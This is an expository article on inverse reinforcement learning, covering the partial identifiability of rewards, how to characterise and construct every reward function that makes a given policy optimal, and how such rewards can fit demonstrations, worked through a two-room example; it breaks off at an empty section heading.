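# Constructing reward functions for a chosen policy, and the identifiability of rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

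## Reward functions, policies and observed behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour, on the assumption that the agent pursues some reward more or less competently. Someone who wants to steer a learner faces nearly the same problem, because they start with a policy they want the learner to adopt and look for a reward function that would bring this about. Both problems involve finding which reward functions make a given policy optimal.

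There is always more than one reward function that explains the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the fact that there can be several reasons for doing the same thing. How much this matters depends on what the reward is used for. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and then trained a helicopter on the result. Any reward that reproduces the flying is enough to copy the pilot in the same machine, but not to predict what the pilot would do in a different one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people's decision rules shift when the regime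 around them changes, so a forecaster needs to know the rewards people actually face, not just a pattern that fits their behaviour.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state s and the action a. The return is the sum of the rewards, with a reward t steps from now weighted by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and J(π) is its expected return.

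The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards for an agent that follows π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

Only one pair of functions satisfies both. The difference Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is the advantage of action a, which is what the agent gains or loses by taking a once instead of following π. Without the superscript, V and Q are the highest values any policy can reach. An action is optimal in a state if it has the highest Q there, and a policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions in every state. This is stricter than requiring the highest possible J, which a policy can reach while prescribing suboptimal actions in states it never visits.

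### Two rooms

Suppose an agent can be in one of two rooms, A and B, and has two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving always takes it to the other room. The discount factor is 0.5. The true reward is 1 for each step the agent begins in B and 0 for each step it begins in A.

The optimal policy is to move to B and stay there. Staying in B forever yields 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, so V(B) = 2. From A, the agent earns nothing on the first step and then receives the discounted value of B, so V(A) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Staying in A for one step and then acting optimally gives Q(A,stay) = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Leaving B and returning on the next step gives Q(B,move) = 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

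| Room | Action | Next room | Reward | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A | move | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | stay | B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | move | A | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

One mistake costs half a unit in either room.

Return is a sum over time, but it becomes easier to handle after regrouping by state and action. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair:

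η^π(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Weighting the rewards by these frequencies gives the expected return:

J(π) = Σ η^π(s,a) R(s,a), summed over all pairs (s,a)

An agent that starts in A and follows the best policy takes (A,move) once, at full weight, so that pair has occupancy 1. It then takes (B,stay) forever, with occupancy 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. The return is 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which agrees with V(A). An agent that starts in A and moves at every step has occupancy 4/3 on (A,move) and 2/3 on (B,move), and its return is 2/3. The occupancy η depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, and the return is linear in the reward. Comparing two policies under an unknown reward therefore means comparing two sums of the same unknown rewards, each with its own fixed weights, which is why linear programming can be used to search for rewards.

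### Three forms of reward

Researchers write rewards as functions of the state alone, R(s), of the state and action, R(s,a), or of the state, action and next state, R(s,a,s′). The true reward in the two-room example has the first form. An example of the third form is a reward of 1 for every step that ends in room B, whichever room it began in. The reward class is the set of reward functions that an observer considers.

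Within one known environment the third form adds nothing to the second. Averaging over next states,

R(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) R(s,a,s′),

leaves the expected return of every policy as it was. In the two rooms, the reward for arriving in B becomes 1 for (A,move), 1 for (B,stay) and 0 for the other two pairs. But Skalse and Abate warn that this equivalence holds only relative to one set of transition probabilities. Suppose the door jams half the time. The averaged reward of (A,move) then falls to 0.5 and that of (B,move) rises to 0.5, although the rule "1 for ending in B" has not changed. Anyone who wants to carry a reward into a new environment has to keep the long form.

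The same policy is optimal under the arrival reward and the true reward. Under the arrival reward, both rooms have a value of 2, and taking the wrong action in either room lowers that value by 1, compared with 0.5 under the true reward. Someone who sees only that the agent goes to B and stays there cannot tell which of the two rewards it is pursuing.

### From behaviour back to reward

An IRL problem consists of an MDP without its reward function and some observed behaviour. To infer a reward from the behaviour, the observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule by which the demonstrator's reward produces its policy. A reward is consistent if it predicts the observed behaviour under that model, and the feasible reward set contains all consistent rewards. The reward is identifiable if ideal data would reduce this set to a single reward, up to stated changes such as an added constant.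 It is only partially identifiable if the remaining rewards would differ by more than those changes.

For an optimal demonstrator, *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines the feasible set as every reward under which no action has a positive advantage over the demonstrator's policy. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) extends the idea to demonstrators whose suboptimality lies between two known bounds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes feasibility geometrically, using occupancy measures. Each policy's occupancy measure is a point, and each reward is a direction. A reward is feasible if no other policy's point lies further in that direction than the demonstrator's.

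The set always contains some useless rewards, such as the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. The 2026 paper fixes the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, which excludes the zero reward. It still allows the reward that is the same everywhere, and every policy is optimal under that one too.

Cao and colleagues mention another simple construction, which gives a positive reward for whatever action the demonstrator takes and zero for any other. This always works if the positive reward is the same in every state, and in the two-room example it gives the arrival reward again. Cao and colleagues allow any positive amounts, but the construction can fail when the amounts differ between states. If the reward is 10 for moving out of A and 1 for staying in B, the agent does best to shuttle between the rooms, collecting 10 on every other step.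 A reward in one state affects which actions are best in another, so a reward can't be fitted to a policy one state at a time.

Most IRL algorithms rest on one of three behavioural models. In the simplest, the demonstrator takes only optimal actions. In the two-room example, this demonstrator always moves out of A and stays in B. This behaviour depends only on the sign of the loss from a mistake, not on its size.

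The second model is Boltzmann rationality, a form of noisy optimality that Ramachandran and Amir used in 2007 in a method that yields a probability distribution over rewards. The demonstrator takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s,a′))

The number β > 0 sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. In room A, the agent moves with probability of about 0.62 when β = 1 and 0.88 when β = 4. These probabilities also depend on how much the agent loses by choosing the worse action. If the reward in B were 2 per step instead of 1, an optimal demonstrator would behave as before, but a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 1 would move out of A with probability 0.73.

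The third, maximal causal entropy (MCE), changes what the demonstrator is after. It maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where H is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities in a state, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and α > 0 is the weight of the bonus. The policy that maximises this total again has exponential form,

π(a|s) = exp(Qsoft(s,a)/α) / Σₐ′ exp(Qsoft(s,a′)/α),

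but it uses "soft" action values, which count future randomness as a benefit:

Qsoft(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Vsoft(s′)

Vsoft(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Qsoft(s,a)/α)

Skalse and Abate motivate the model with a traveller who picks a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because a missed connection would ruin the faster one. People with limited planning ability avoid strategies that are sensitive to mistakes, and the entropy bonus partly captures this tendency.

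In the two rooms with α = 1, the soft values are about 1.95 for A and 2.95 for B. They differ by 1, as the ordinary values do, so the MCE demonstrator behaves the same as the Boltzmann-rational one with β = 1. This match is specific to the example, because both rooms offer the same choices. In a state with n equally good actions, the soft value includes an extra α log n, so an MCE demonstrator tends to favour states that leave more options open, while a Boltzmann-rational one does not. An observer who assumes the wrong model will interpret a preference for more options as a reward for particular states, or the reverse.

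### What the observer has to go on

The most generous assumption is that the observer knows the whole policy, meaning the probability of every action in every state. Most theoretical work starts from this assumption because it separates the ambiguity of the reward from the problem of having too little data.

Real observers usually have trajectories, which are ordered records of states and actions. Cao and colleagues describe when these are as informative as the policy itself. If every state occurs infinitely often, the share of visits to s on which the agent took a converges to π(a|s), and a similar count recovers the transition probabilities. An MCE demonstrator meets this condition as long as every state can be reached from every other, because it eventually tries every action. An optimal demonstrator may not meet it. In the two-room example, a trajectory that begins in B stays there forever,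 so it never shows what the agent would do in A.

A third kind of evidence is a person's judgement of which of two trajectories is better, which does not require the agent to act. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, idealise this as a complete ordering of trajectories by their return. They treat every data source as a function from reward functions to data, so two rewards with the same output remain indistinguishable however much data is collected from that source. Nothing computed from a policy can therefore narrow down the reward further than the policy itself does, but comparisons can, because they are not computed from the policy.

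Suppose one agent starts in B, moves to A immediately and stays there. Another starts in A, waits one step, then moves to B and stays there. The true reward gives the first trajectory a return of 1 and the second 0.5, while the arrival reward gives them 0 and 1. A single truthful comparison of the two trajectories can therefore distinguish two rewards that no number of demonstrations by an optimal agent could. However, someone must be able to judge trajectories that no competent agent would produce.

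### From control theory to machine learning

The question is older than reinforcement learning. Control engineers called a policy a control law, and instead of a reward to maximise they had a performance index or loss to minimise. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Bellman and Kalaba started from an optimal policy and the constraints of the problem, and worked back to the criteria that lead to it in some simple cases. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman asked for all the performance indices that make a given control law optimal, restricting the question to linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic losses. He showed that a stable law is optimal for some such loss exactly when its return difference, a standard measure of the effect of feedback, has absolute value of at least one at all frequencies, so some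 stable laws are not optimal for any loss in this class.

The restriction matters because a free choice of loss function can make any control system optimal, even an unstable one, as Obermayer and Muckler (1965) observed in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*. They kept Kalman's conditions and applied the method to mathematical models of human operators to try to learn what the operators minimise, but their data were inconclusive. Even within the linear-quadratic class, a control law seldom determines a unique loss function. Casti (1974), in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, found that it does so only when there are as many independent controls as state variables. Economists took up related questions in the same decade to determine utility functions from observed choices.

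Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning, partly to model humans and animals, whose rewards nobody can write down in advance. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then gave it the form that most later work uses. The policy alone is enough for imitation, but they wanted the reward because it is often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior", as quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of this field and its counterpart in economics.

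Ng and Russell characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, assuming that reward depends only on the state. They also derived three algorithms, two for an observer who knows the entire policy and one for an observer with a finite number of trajectories. All three face degeneracy, their term for the large set of rewards that fit equally well. To choose among these rewards, they proposed what they called a natural heuristic, which prefers the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from other policies. A linear program can find this reward, but nothing in the demonstrator's behaviour implies that it is the true one.

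## Every reward function that makes a given policy optimal

In the best case, the observer knows the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's whole policy, and knows that this policy is optimal. Only the reward is unknown. The Bellman equations then exactly describe the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the policy optimal. Someone who wants to make a policy optimal can use the same description to build a reward for it.

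### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell started with rewards that depend only on the state. Such a reward is a vector R with one entry per state. Let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probability of each next state after action a, and let P_π list the same probabilities for the action that the policy π takes. The value of the policy satisfies V^π = R + γP_πV^π, and solving for V^π gives

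V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1.

The policy is optimal exactly when the agent can't gain by departing from it for a single step. An agent that takes action a in state s gets R(s) now and γ times the expected value of the next state. R(s) is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison. The policy's own action is therefore at least as good as a in every state if P_πV^π ≥ P_aV^π. Substituting the formula for V^π gives the condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*:

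(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

which is one inequality per state for each action.

In the two-room example, the given policy moves to room B and stays there, so V^π(B) = 2R(B) and V^π(A) = R(A) + R(B). The two possible mistakes, staying in A and leaving B, both put the agent in A when it could have been in B. Both inequalities therefore reduce to V^π(B) ≥ V^π(A), so the policy is optimal for every state-only reward with R(B) ≥ R(A).

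All the inequalities are linear with zero on the right-hand side, so the sum of two solutions is also a solution, and so is any positive multiple of a solution. The solutions therefore form a convex cone, which is a half-plane in the two-room example. The cone always contains the constant rewards. If every state has reward c, every state has value c/(1 − γ), so it makes no difference where an action leads and the left-hand side is zero. For the same reason, adding a constant to any solution leaves the left-hand side unchanged.

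In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) show that adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, not just the one observed. They treat the choice among such rewards as a choice of units, like counting in dollars or cents, and rescale every non-constant reward to run from 0 to 1. In the two-room example, this turns every non-constant solution into the true reward, but only because there are two states. With d states, fixing the constant and the scale leaves d − 2 numbers undetermined.

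Constant rewards are harder to rule out because they make every policy optimal. Amin and Singh point out that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise an agent with a constant reward would have to misidentify some agents that have preferences, because the two kinds of agent can behave identically.

### A recipe for every reward

Ng and Russell's condition is a test that a proposed reward passes or fails. For rewards that may also depend on the action, there is a formula that generates every reward that passes. It has three steps:

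1. In each state s, choose which actions are to be optimal. There must be at least one.
2. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each state.
3. For each remaining action, choose any margin g(s,a) > 0. For the actions chosen in step 1, set g(s,a) = 0.

The reward is then

R(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γ E[Ψ(s′)] − g(s,a),

where the expectation is over the next state s′ after taking a in s.

To see that this works, move the expectation to the other side. R(s,a) + γE[Ψ(s′)] equals Ψ(s) for the chosen actions and is smaller than Ψ(s) for all others, so

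Ψ(s) = maxₐ ( R(s,a) + γ E[Ψ(s′)] ).

This is the Bellman optimality equation, which the optimal value function V satisfies. It has only one solution. If D is the largest gap between two solutions in any state, their right-hand sides differ by at most γD, so D ≤ γD, and D must be 0. Therefore Ψ is the optimal value function, and Q(s,a) = Ψ(s) − g(s,a). This means the chosen actions are optimal, every other action is worse, and g(s,a) is what the agent loses by taking a once.

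The recipe also produces every reward with the chosen optimal actions. Given any such reward, let Ψ be its optimal value function V, and let g(s,a) = V(s) − Q(s,a). The Bellman equation for Q gives R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], which is the formula above. Skalse and colleagues state this result as a theorem about transforming rewards, in which two rewards have the same optimal actions exactly when an optimality-preserving transformation leads from one to the other. The second reward only has to share the first's optimal actions, and its Ψ and margins can be chosen afresh, even though the word "transformation" suggests modifying the first reward.

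For the two rooms, the formula gives:

R(A,stay) = 0.5 Ψ(A) − g(A,stay)

R(A,move) = Ψ(A) − 0.5 Ψ(B)

R(B,stay) = 0.5 Ψ(B)

R(B,move) = Ψ(B) − 0.5 Ψ(A) − g(B,move)

The table shows four sets of choices. All four make it uniquely optimal to move to B and stay there.

| Reward | Ψ(A) | Ψ(B) | Margin in A | Margin in B | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
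| Arrival | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exit bonus | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 0 | −6 |
| Sitting still | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The exit bonus shows how little we can infer about what the agent values from its behaviour. Room A has value 10 and room B has value 0, yet the agent leaves A at once and never returns. Leaving gives a reward of 10, while staying in A forever would yield only 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8. The agent doesn't go back to collect the bonus again because returning gives a reward of −6 and the discounted value of being in A is only 5.

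### Counting the free numbers

A reward of the form R(s,a) consists of |S||A| numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. If only one action is optimal in each state, the recipe has |S| free values of Ψ and |S|(|A| − 1) margins, which also add up to |S||A|. Knowing an optimal policy completely therefore fixes none of these numbers and only requires the margins to be positive. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gets the same dimension by writing each feasible reward in terms of an arbitrary value vector and non-positive advantages.

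An optimal demonstrator's behavior gives an exact equation for the reward only when the demonstrator is indifferent between actions. If it sometimes stays in A and sometimes moves, both actions must be optimal, so the margin in A is zero and R(A,stay) is half of Ψ(A). Each additional optimal action removes one free number.

When rewards also depend on the next state, Skalse and Abate count |S||A|(|S| − 1) additional dimensions in which the rewards can vary without changing any expected reward R(s,a). In the two-room example, eight numbers specify the reward: two values of Ψ, two margins, and four that don't affect the expected rewards.

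### Shaping, scaling and redistribution

Researchers knew several ways of changing a reward without changing the optimal policies before they had the full recipe, and each corresponds to changing some of its ingredients. The best known is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole trajectory these additions nearly all cancel:

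(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Shaping changes the return of every trajectory from the same starting state by the same amount, so the agent's choices cannot affect that change. In the recipe, shaping replaces Ψ with Ψ − Φ and does not change the margins.

For example, let Φ(A) = −1 and Φ(B) = 0 and apply this to the true reward. The reward is now 0.5 for staying in A, 1 for leaving A, 1 for staying in B and 0.5 for leaving B. Both rooms have a value of 2, and a mistake in either room still lowers the return by 0.5.

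Positive scaling multiplies Ψ and all the margins by the same number. Doubling the shaped reward gives 1, 2, 2 and 1, with a value of 4 in both rooms and margins of 1. Subtracting 1 from each reward then gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is the arrival reward. Subtracting a constant is a case of shaping, here with Φ = 2 in both rooms, so the arrival reward is the true reward after shaping and doubling. A truthful comparison of two trajectories could distinguish the two rewards earlier only because the trajectories began in different rooms, where shaping shifts the return by different amounts.

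S′-redistribution changes the rewards for the possible next states but keeps their average, so it changes neither Ψ nor the margins. Suppose the door jams half the time when the agent tries to move out of A. Rewards of 6 for getting through and −6 for finding the door jammed average to 0, the true reward for trying. When the door always works, redistribution can only alter the rewards of transitions that never happen. For example, the reward for choosing "move" in A and remaining in A could be 1,000 without affecting any policy's return.

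According to the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, any addition to the reward that doesn't have the shaping form will, for some transition probabilities and some original reward, make all the new optimal policies suboptimal under the original reward. Shaping is therefore the only addition that someone can rely on without knowing the environment. If they do know it, they can also change the margins.

The margins determine how much worse other policies are. Because the Ψ terms cancel along a trajectory just as the Φ terms do, the return of any policy under a reward from the recipe is

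J(π) = E[Ψ(s₀)] − Σ η^π(s,a) g(s,a).

The first term depends only on where the agent starts. The second multiplies each margin by how often the policy makes the corresponding mistake. Two rewards with the same optimal actions therefore rank all policies in the same order if their margins are proportional. The converse also holds. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards give the same ranking only if they differ by shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution, and none of these changes the ratios between margins.

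By this standard, even the exit bonus is equivalent to the true reward, since both have equal margins in the two rooms, but the reward for sitting still is not. Under the true reward, an agent that starts in A and can only repeat one action forever gets 2/3 by always moving and 0 by always staying. Under the reward for sitting still, it gets 0 by always moving and 0.5 by always staying. The two rewards have the same optimal policy but give opposite rankings of these two flawed policies. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs of rewards exist in every environment except those with one state and two actions.

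### Choosing one reward

An algorithm has to return a single reward, so it needs a rule for picking one from the set. A solver that receives only the optimality constraints may return a constant reward, depending on how it breaks ties, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* warns. Ng and Russell's linear programme avoids this by favouring large margins. In the form that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) gives, it maximises

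Σₛ min over a ≠ π(s) of [ (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

subject to the optimality condition and to −Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax. The first sum adds up, over all states, the gap between the policy's action and the next-best one. The second penalises large rewards and tends to set many of them to exactly zero, with λ controlling the strength of the penalty. The bound Rmax is necessary because the solutions form a cone. Doubling a reward doubles its margins, so without a bound the objective could grow forever. The minimum in each state isn't linear, but the solver can replace it with an extra variable that must not exceed any of the gaps.

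In the two rooms with Rmax = 1, the gap is R(B) − R(A) in both states, so the objective is 2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). The solution is −1 in A and 1 in B when λ is below 2, and zero in both rooms when λ is above 2. The zero solution is the degenerate reward the method was supposed to avoid.

The first of these answers is only a rescaled version of the true reward, but this no longer holds if the observer lets the reward depend on the action as well. With the same bound and penalty, the sum of the two margins is 2R(B,stay) − R(A,stay) − R(B,move), and the solution goes through three stages as λ increases:

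| Penalty | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Margin in A | Margin in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| λ between 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| λ above 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No value of λ produces the true reward, or any nonzero reward with equal margins in the two rooms. The demonstrator behaves the same way in every row, and only the observer's setting changes.

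Other rules give different rewards. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) proposes maximising the difference in return between the expert and some policy known to be worse. If the agent starts in A and the worse policy always stays, the difference to maximise is R(A,move) + R(B,stay) − 2R(A,stay), so with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, moving out of A gets a reward of 1. If the worse policy always moves, it moves out of A more often than the expert does, so the same rule gives that action a reward of −1. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another variant with a soft margin, which allows violations of the optimality condition but penalises them.

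These rules help avoid rewards that a learner can't learn from. A large margin also keeps the policy optimal if the estimated transition probabilities are slightly wrong. But neither benefit is evidence about the demonstrator, because an optimal demonstrator acts the same way whatever the size of the margin. Inferring a large margin from a lack of mistakes requires assuming that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. That is a noisy model of behaviour, whereas the linear programme is based on optimal behaviour.

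### If the demonstrator leaves out an optimal action

The recipe gives a strictly positive margin to every action that the demonstrator never takes. This is justified only if the demonstrator takes every optimal action with nonzero probability, which Skalse and colleagues call being maximally supportive. They also assume that the probabilities depend only on which actions are optimal. Otherwise a demonstrator could, in principle, encode its entire reward function in the digits of the probability it uses to break a tie.

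Many demonstrators are not maximally supportive. For example, someone with two equally good routes to work may always take the same one. Without the assumption of maximal support, an untaken action may be as good as the one taken, so its margin can also be zero. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) define their feasible sets this way, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Ng and Russell's condition also allows zero margins, since it uses "at least as good as" instead of "better than". Constant rewards therefore satisfy the looser definition, because they make every margin zero. In the two rooms, the stricter definition excludes them by requiring R(B) > R(A).

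Under the looser definition, rewards also no longer fall into separate groups according to the behaviour they explain. The zero reward can explain moving to B and staying there, as the true reward can, and it can also explain moving to A and staying there, as the negative of the true reward can. But the true reward and its negative have no optimal policy in common. Skalse and colleagues therefore leave this case out of their classification.

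Wrongly assuming maximal support can do less harm than allowing for ties. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and the demonstrator receives a reward of 0.5 for each step it stays in A, 0 for moving from A to B, and 1 for each step in B. Starting from A, staying forever and moving to B both return 1, and the demonstrator always moves. An observer who assumes maximal support will wrongly infer that staying is worse. The learned reward then rules out a harmless alternative, but its optimal policy is still optimal for the demonstrator. An observer who allows for ties may infer the zero reward, which makes every policy optimal. An agent trained on it may leave B and lose return that the demonstrator cares about.

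Skalse and Abate nevertheless prove that the optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. Their standard is stricter because it requires the learned reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, and an observer who overlooks a tie between optimal actions misses some of those policies. The mistake is harmless to someone who only needs one good policy, but it matters to someone who wants to know what else the demonstrator would have accepted.

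## Making a chosen policy optimal without contradicting the demonstrations

An optimal demonstrator that starts in B never shows what it would do in A. Someone who wants a learner to adopt a target policy can therefore choose that policy's actions freely in the states the demonstrator doesn't visit. As long as the policy agrees with the demonstrator in the visited states, some reward makes it optimal and fits all the demonstrations.

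### The construction

Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and takes a single action in each state it visits. Let the target policy μ take the same action in those states and any action in the others. Then some reward predicts every observed trajectory and makes μ the only optimal policy.

The proof uses the three-step recipe for generating rewards to make μ(s) the only optimal action in every state, visited or not, with any values Ψ(s) and any positive margins. This makes μ the only optimal policy, so an optimal demonstrator with this reward would follow it. Because μ matches the observed behaviour in every visited state, this demonstrator would produce the same trajectories from the same starting states, without ever reaching an unvisited state.

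The simplest version sets Ψ to 0 and all margins to 1, which gives a reward of 0 for the target's action and −1 for any other. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, use this reward for the expert's actions to show that a consistent reward always exists. It works just as well for a target's actions. An agent that follows the target always receives 0, and each deviation gives it −1, so the target is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, and the reward's designer doesn't need to know them.

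Theorem 3.6 of Skalse and colleagues shows that the recipe also covers every other consistent reward. It again assumes a maximally supportive demonstrator. A reward R is then consistent with the demonstrator's trajectories exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

E[ R(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s) for all s and a,

with equality if and only if a belongs to a set O(s). In visited states, O(s) must contain exactly the demonstrated actions. In all other states, it can be any non-empty set of actions. As in the recipe, Ψ is then the optimal value function and O(s) the set of optimal actions. The demonstrations therefore say nothing about which actions are optimal in unvisited states.

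If the demonstrator mixes several actions in one state, all of them must remain optimal. A target policy that always picks the same one of these actions in that state can still be optimal, but not uniquely optimal.

### Rewards for leaving the visited states

Although any action can be optimal in an unvisited state, the rewards there are not completely free. Suppose action a leads out of a visited state s, and the demonstrator never takes it. The condition above requires

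R(s,a) < Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)].

The more valuable the states beyond an exit are, the less reward the agent can receive for taking it, because otherwise the demonstrator would have left. Skalse and colleagues say that the rewards for leaving may have to "compensate" for the values of the states the exits lead to. Changing the rewards in the unvisited states without adjusting the rewards for leaving can therefore contradict the demonstrations.

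In the two-room example, the demonstrator starts in B and always stays there, and the target policy is to stay in both rooms. Suppose every reward keeps its true value except the reward for staying in A, which is x. An agent starting in A gets 2x by staying there forever, and still gets 1 by moving to B and staying there. The target policy therefore requires x to be above 0.5.

The demonstration sets the upper limit on x. Staying in B yields 2. Leaving B yields 1 immediately and then the discounted value of staying in A, for a total of 1 + 0.5 × 2x = 1 + x. This total must be less than 2, so x must be below 1.

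| x | Best action in A | Best action in B | Fits the demonstration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | move | stay | yes |
| 0.5 | either | stay | yes |
| between 0.5 and 1 | stay | stay | yes |
| 1 | stay | either | only if the demonstrator can ignore a tie |
| above 1 | stay | move | no |

At x = 0.6, staying is optimal in both states: staying in A returns 1.2 and moving returns 1, while staying in B returns 2 and leaving returns 1.6. This reward fits everything the observer has seen and differs from the true reward in only one number. An agent that optimises it gets the best possible true return if it starts in B, but if it starts in A, it stays there and gets a true return of 0 instead of 1. Watching the demonstrator in B for longer would not reveal the error.

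The limit at 1 exists only because the reward for leaving B is still 1. For a larger x, that reward has to be below 2 − x. For example, the reward for staying in A can be 10 per step if the reward for leaving B is −9. Room A then has a value of 20 and room B only 2, but an agent in B still does best to stay, since leaving yields −9 + 0.5 × 20 = 1. Anyone who can lower the rewards for leaving the visited states can make the values of the unvisited states as high as they like.

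### Targets that contradict a demonstrated action

Suppose the target policy is to leave B and then stay in A. The demonstrator stays in B, so staying must be optimal there, and leaving can at best tie with it. The two tie at x = 1, where both yield 2. The target policy and the demonstrator's are then both optimal, and which one the learner adopts depends on how it breaks ties.

Maximal support rules out even this. A maximally supportive demonstrator would sometimes leave B if there were a tie, so one that never leaves isn't indifferent. A consistent reward can therefore control whether an agent enters the states that the demonstrator visited, but not what the agent does in them.

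With finite data, an observer can't be certain that the demonstrator never takes an action. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore assume that any action the demonstrator ever takes in a state has probability at least Δ there. If Δ is 0.1, a demonstrator that sometimes leaves B has less than a 5% chance of staying 29 times in a row. Without a minimum, the demonstrator could leave so rarely that no fixed number of observations would be enough to tell whether it ever does.

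### Adding demonstrators

A demonstrator that starts in A would immediately remove the freedom there. If it moves to B and the other rewards keep their true values, x must be below 0.5, and the target policy of staying in both rooms can no longer be made optimal. Adding demonstrators that start in B does much less to remove this freedom, even if some of them wander into A.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives a condition under which a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the feasible set. The observer must declare an upper limit ε′ on the gap between the new demonstrator's return and the optimal return. Let α be the share of the new demonstrator's discounted time spent on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and let n be the number of pairs already visited. If rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, the set shrinks when ε′ < α/n.

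Suppose a second demonstrator starts in B and moves at every step. The first demonstrator only ever stayed in B, so n = 1 and α = 1. With the true reward rescaled to sum to 1 and returns multiplied by 1 − γ, the second demonstrator falls short of the optimal return by 1/6. If the observer declares 1/6 as the limit on this shortfall, the condition holds. The second demonstration excludes, for example, a reward function that rewards only staying in B, because constant moving would then fall short by 1.

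However, it doesn't exclude the reward with x = 0.6, under which the shortfall is only about 0.13. No other demonstrator starting in B would exclude it either, since a positive reward for staying in A makes detours through A look less suboptimal. The paper also proves that, under suitable conditions, demonstrations from imperfect demonstrators can be enough to recover the feasible set of an optimal one. But the optimal demonstrator would also start in B, and its feasible set contains x = 0.6 too.

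### Unknown transition probabilities

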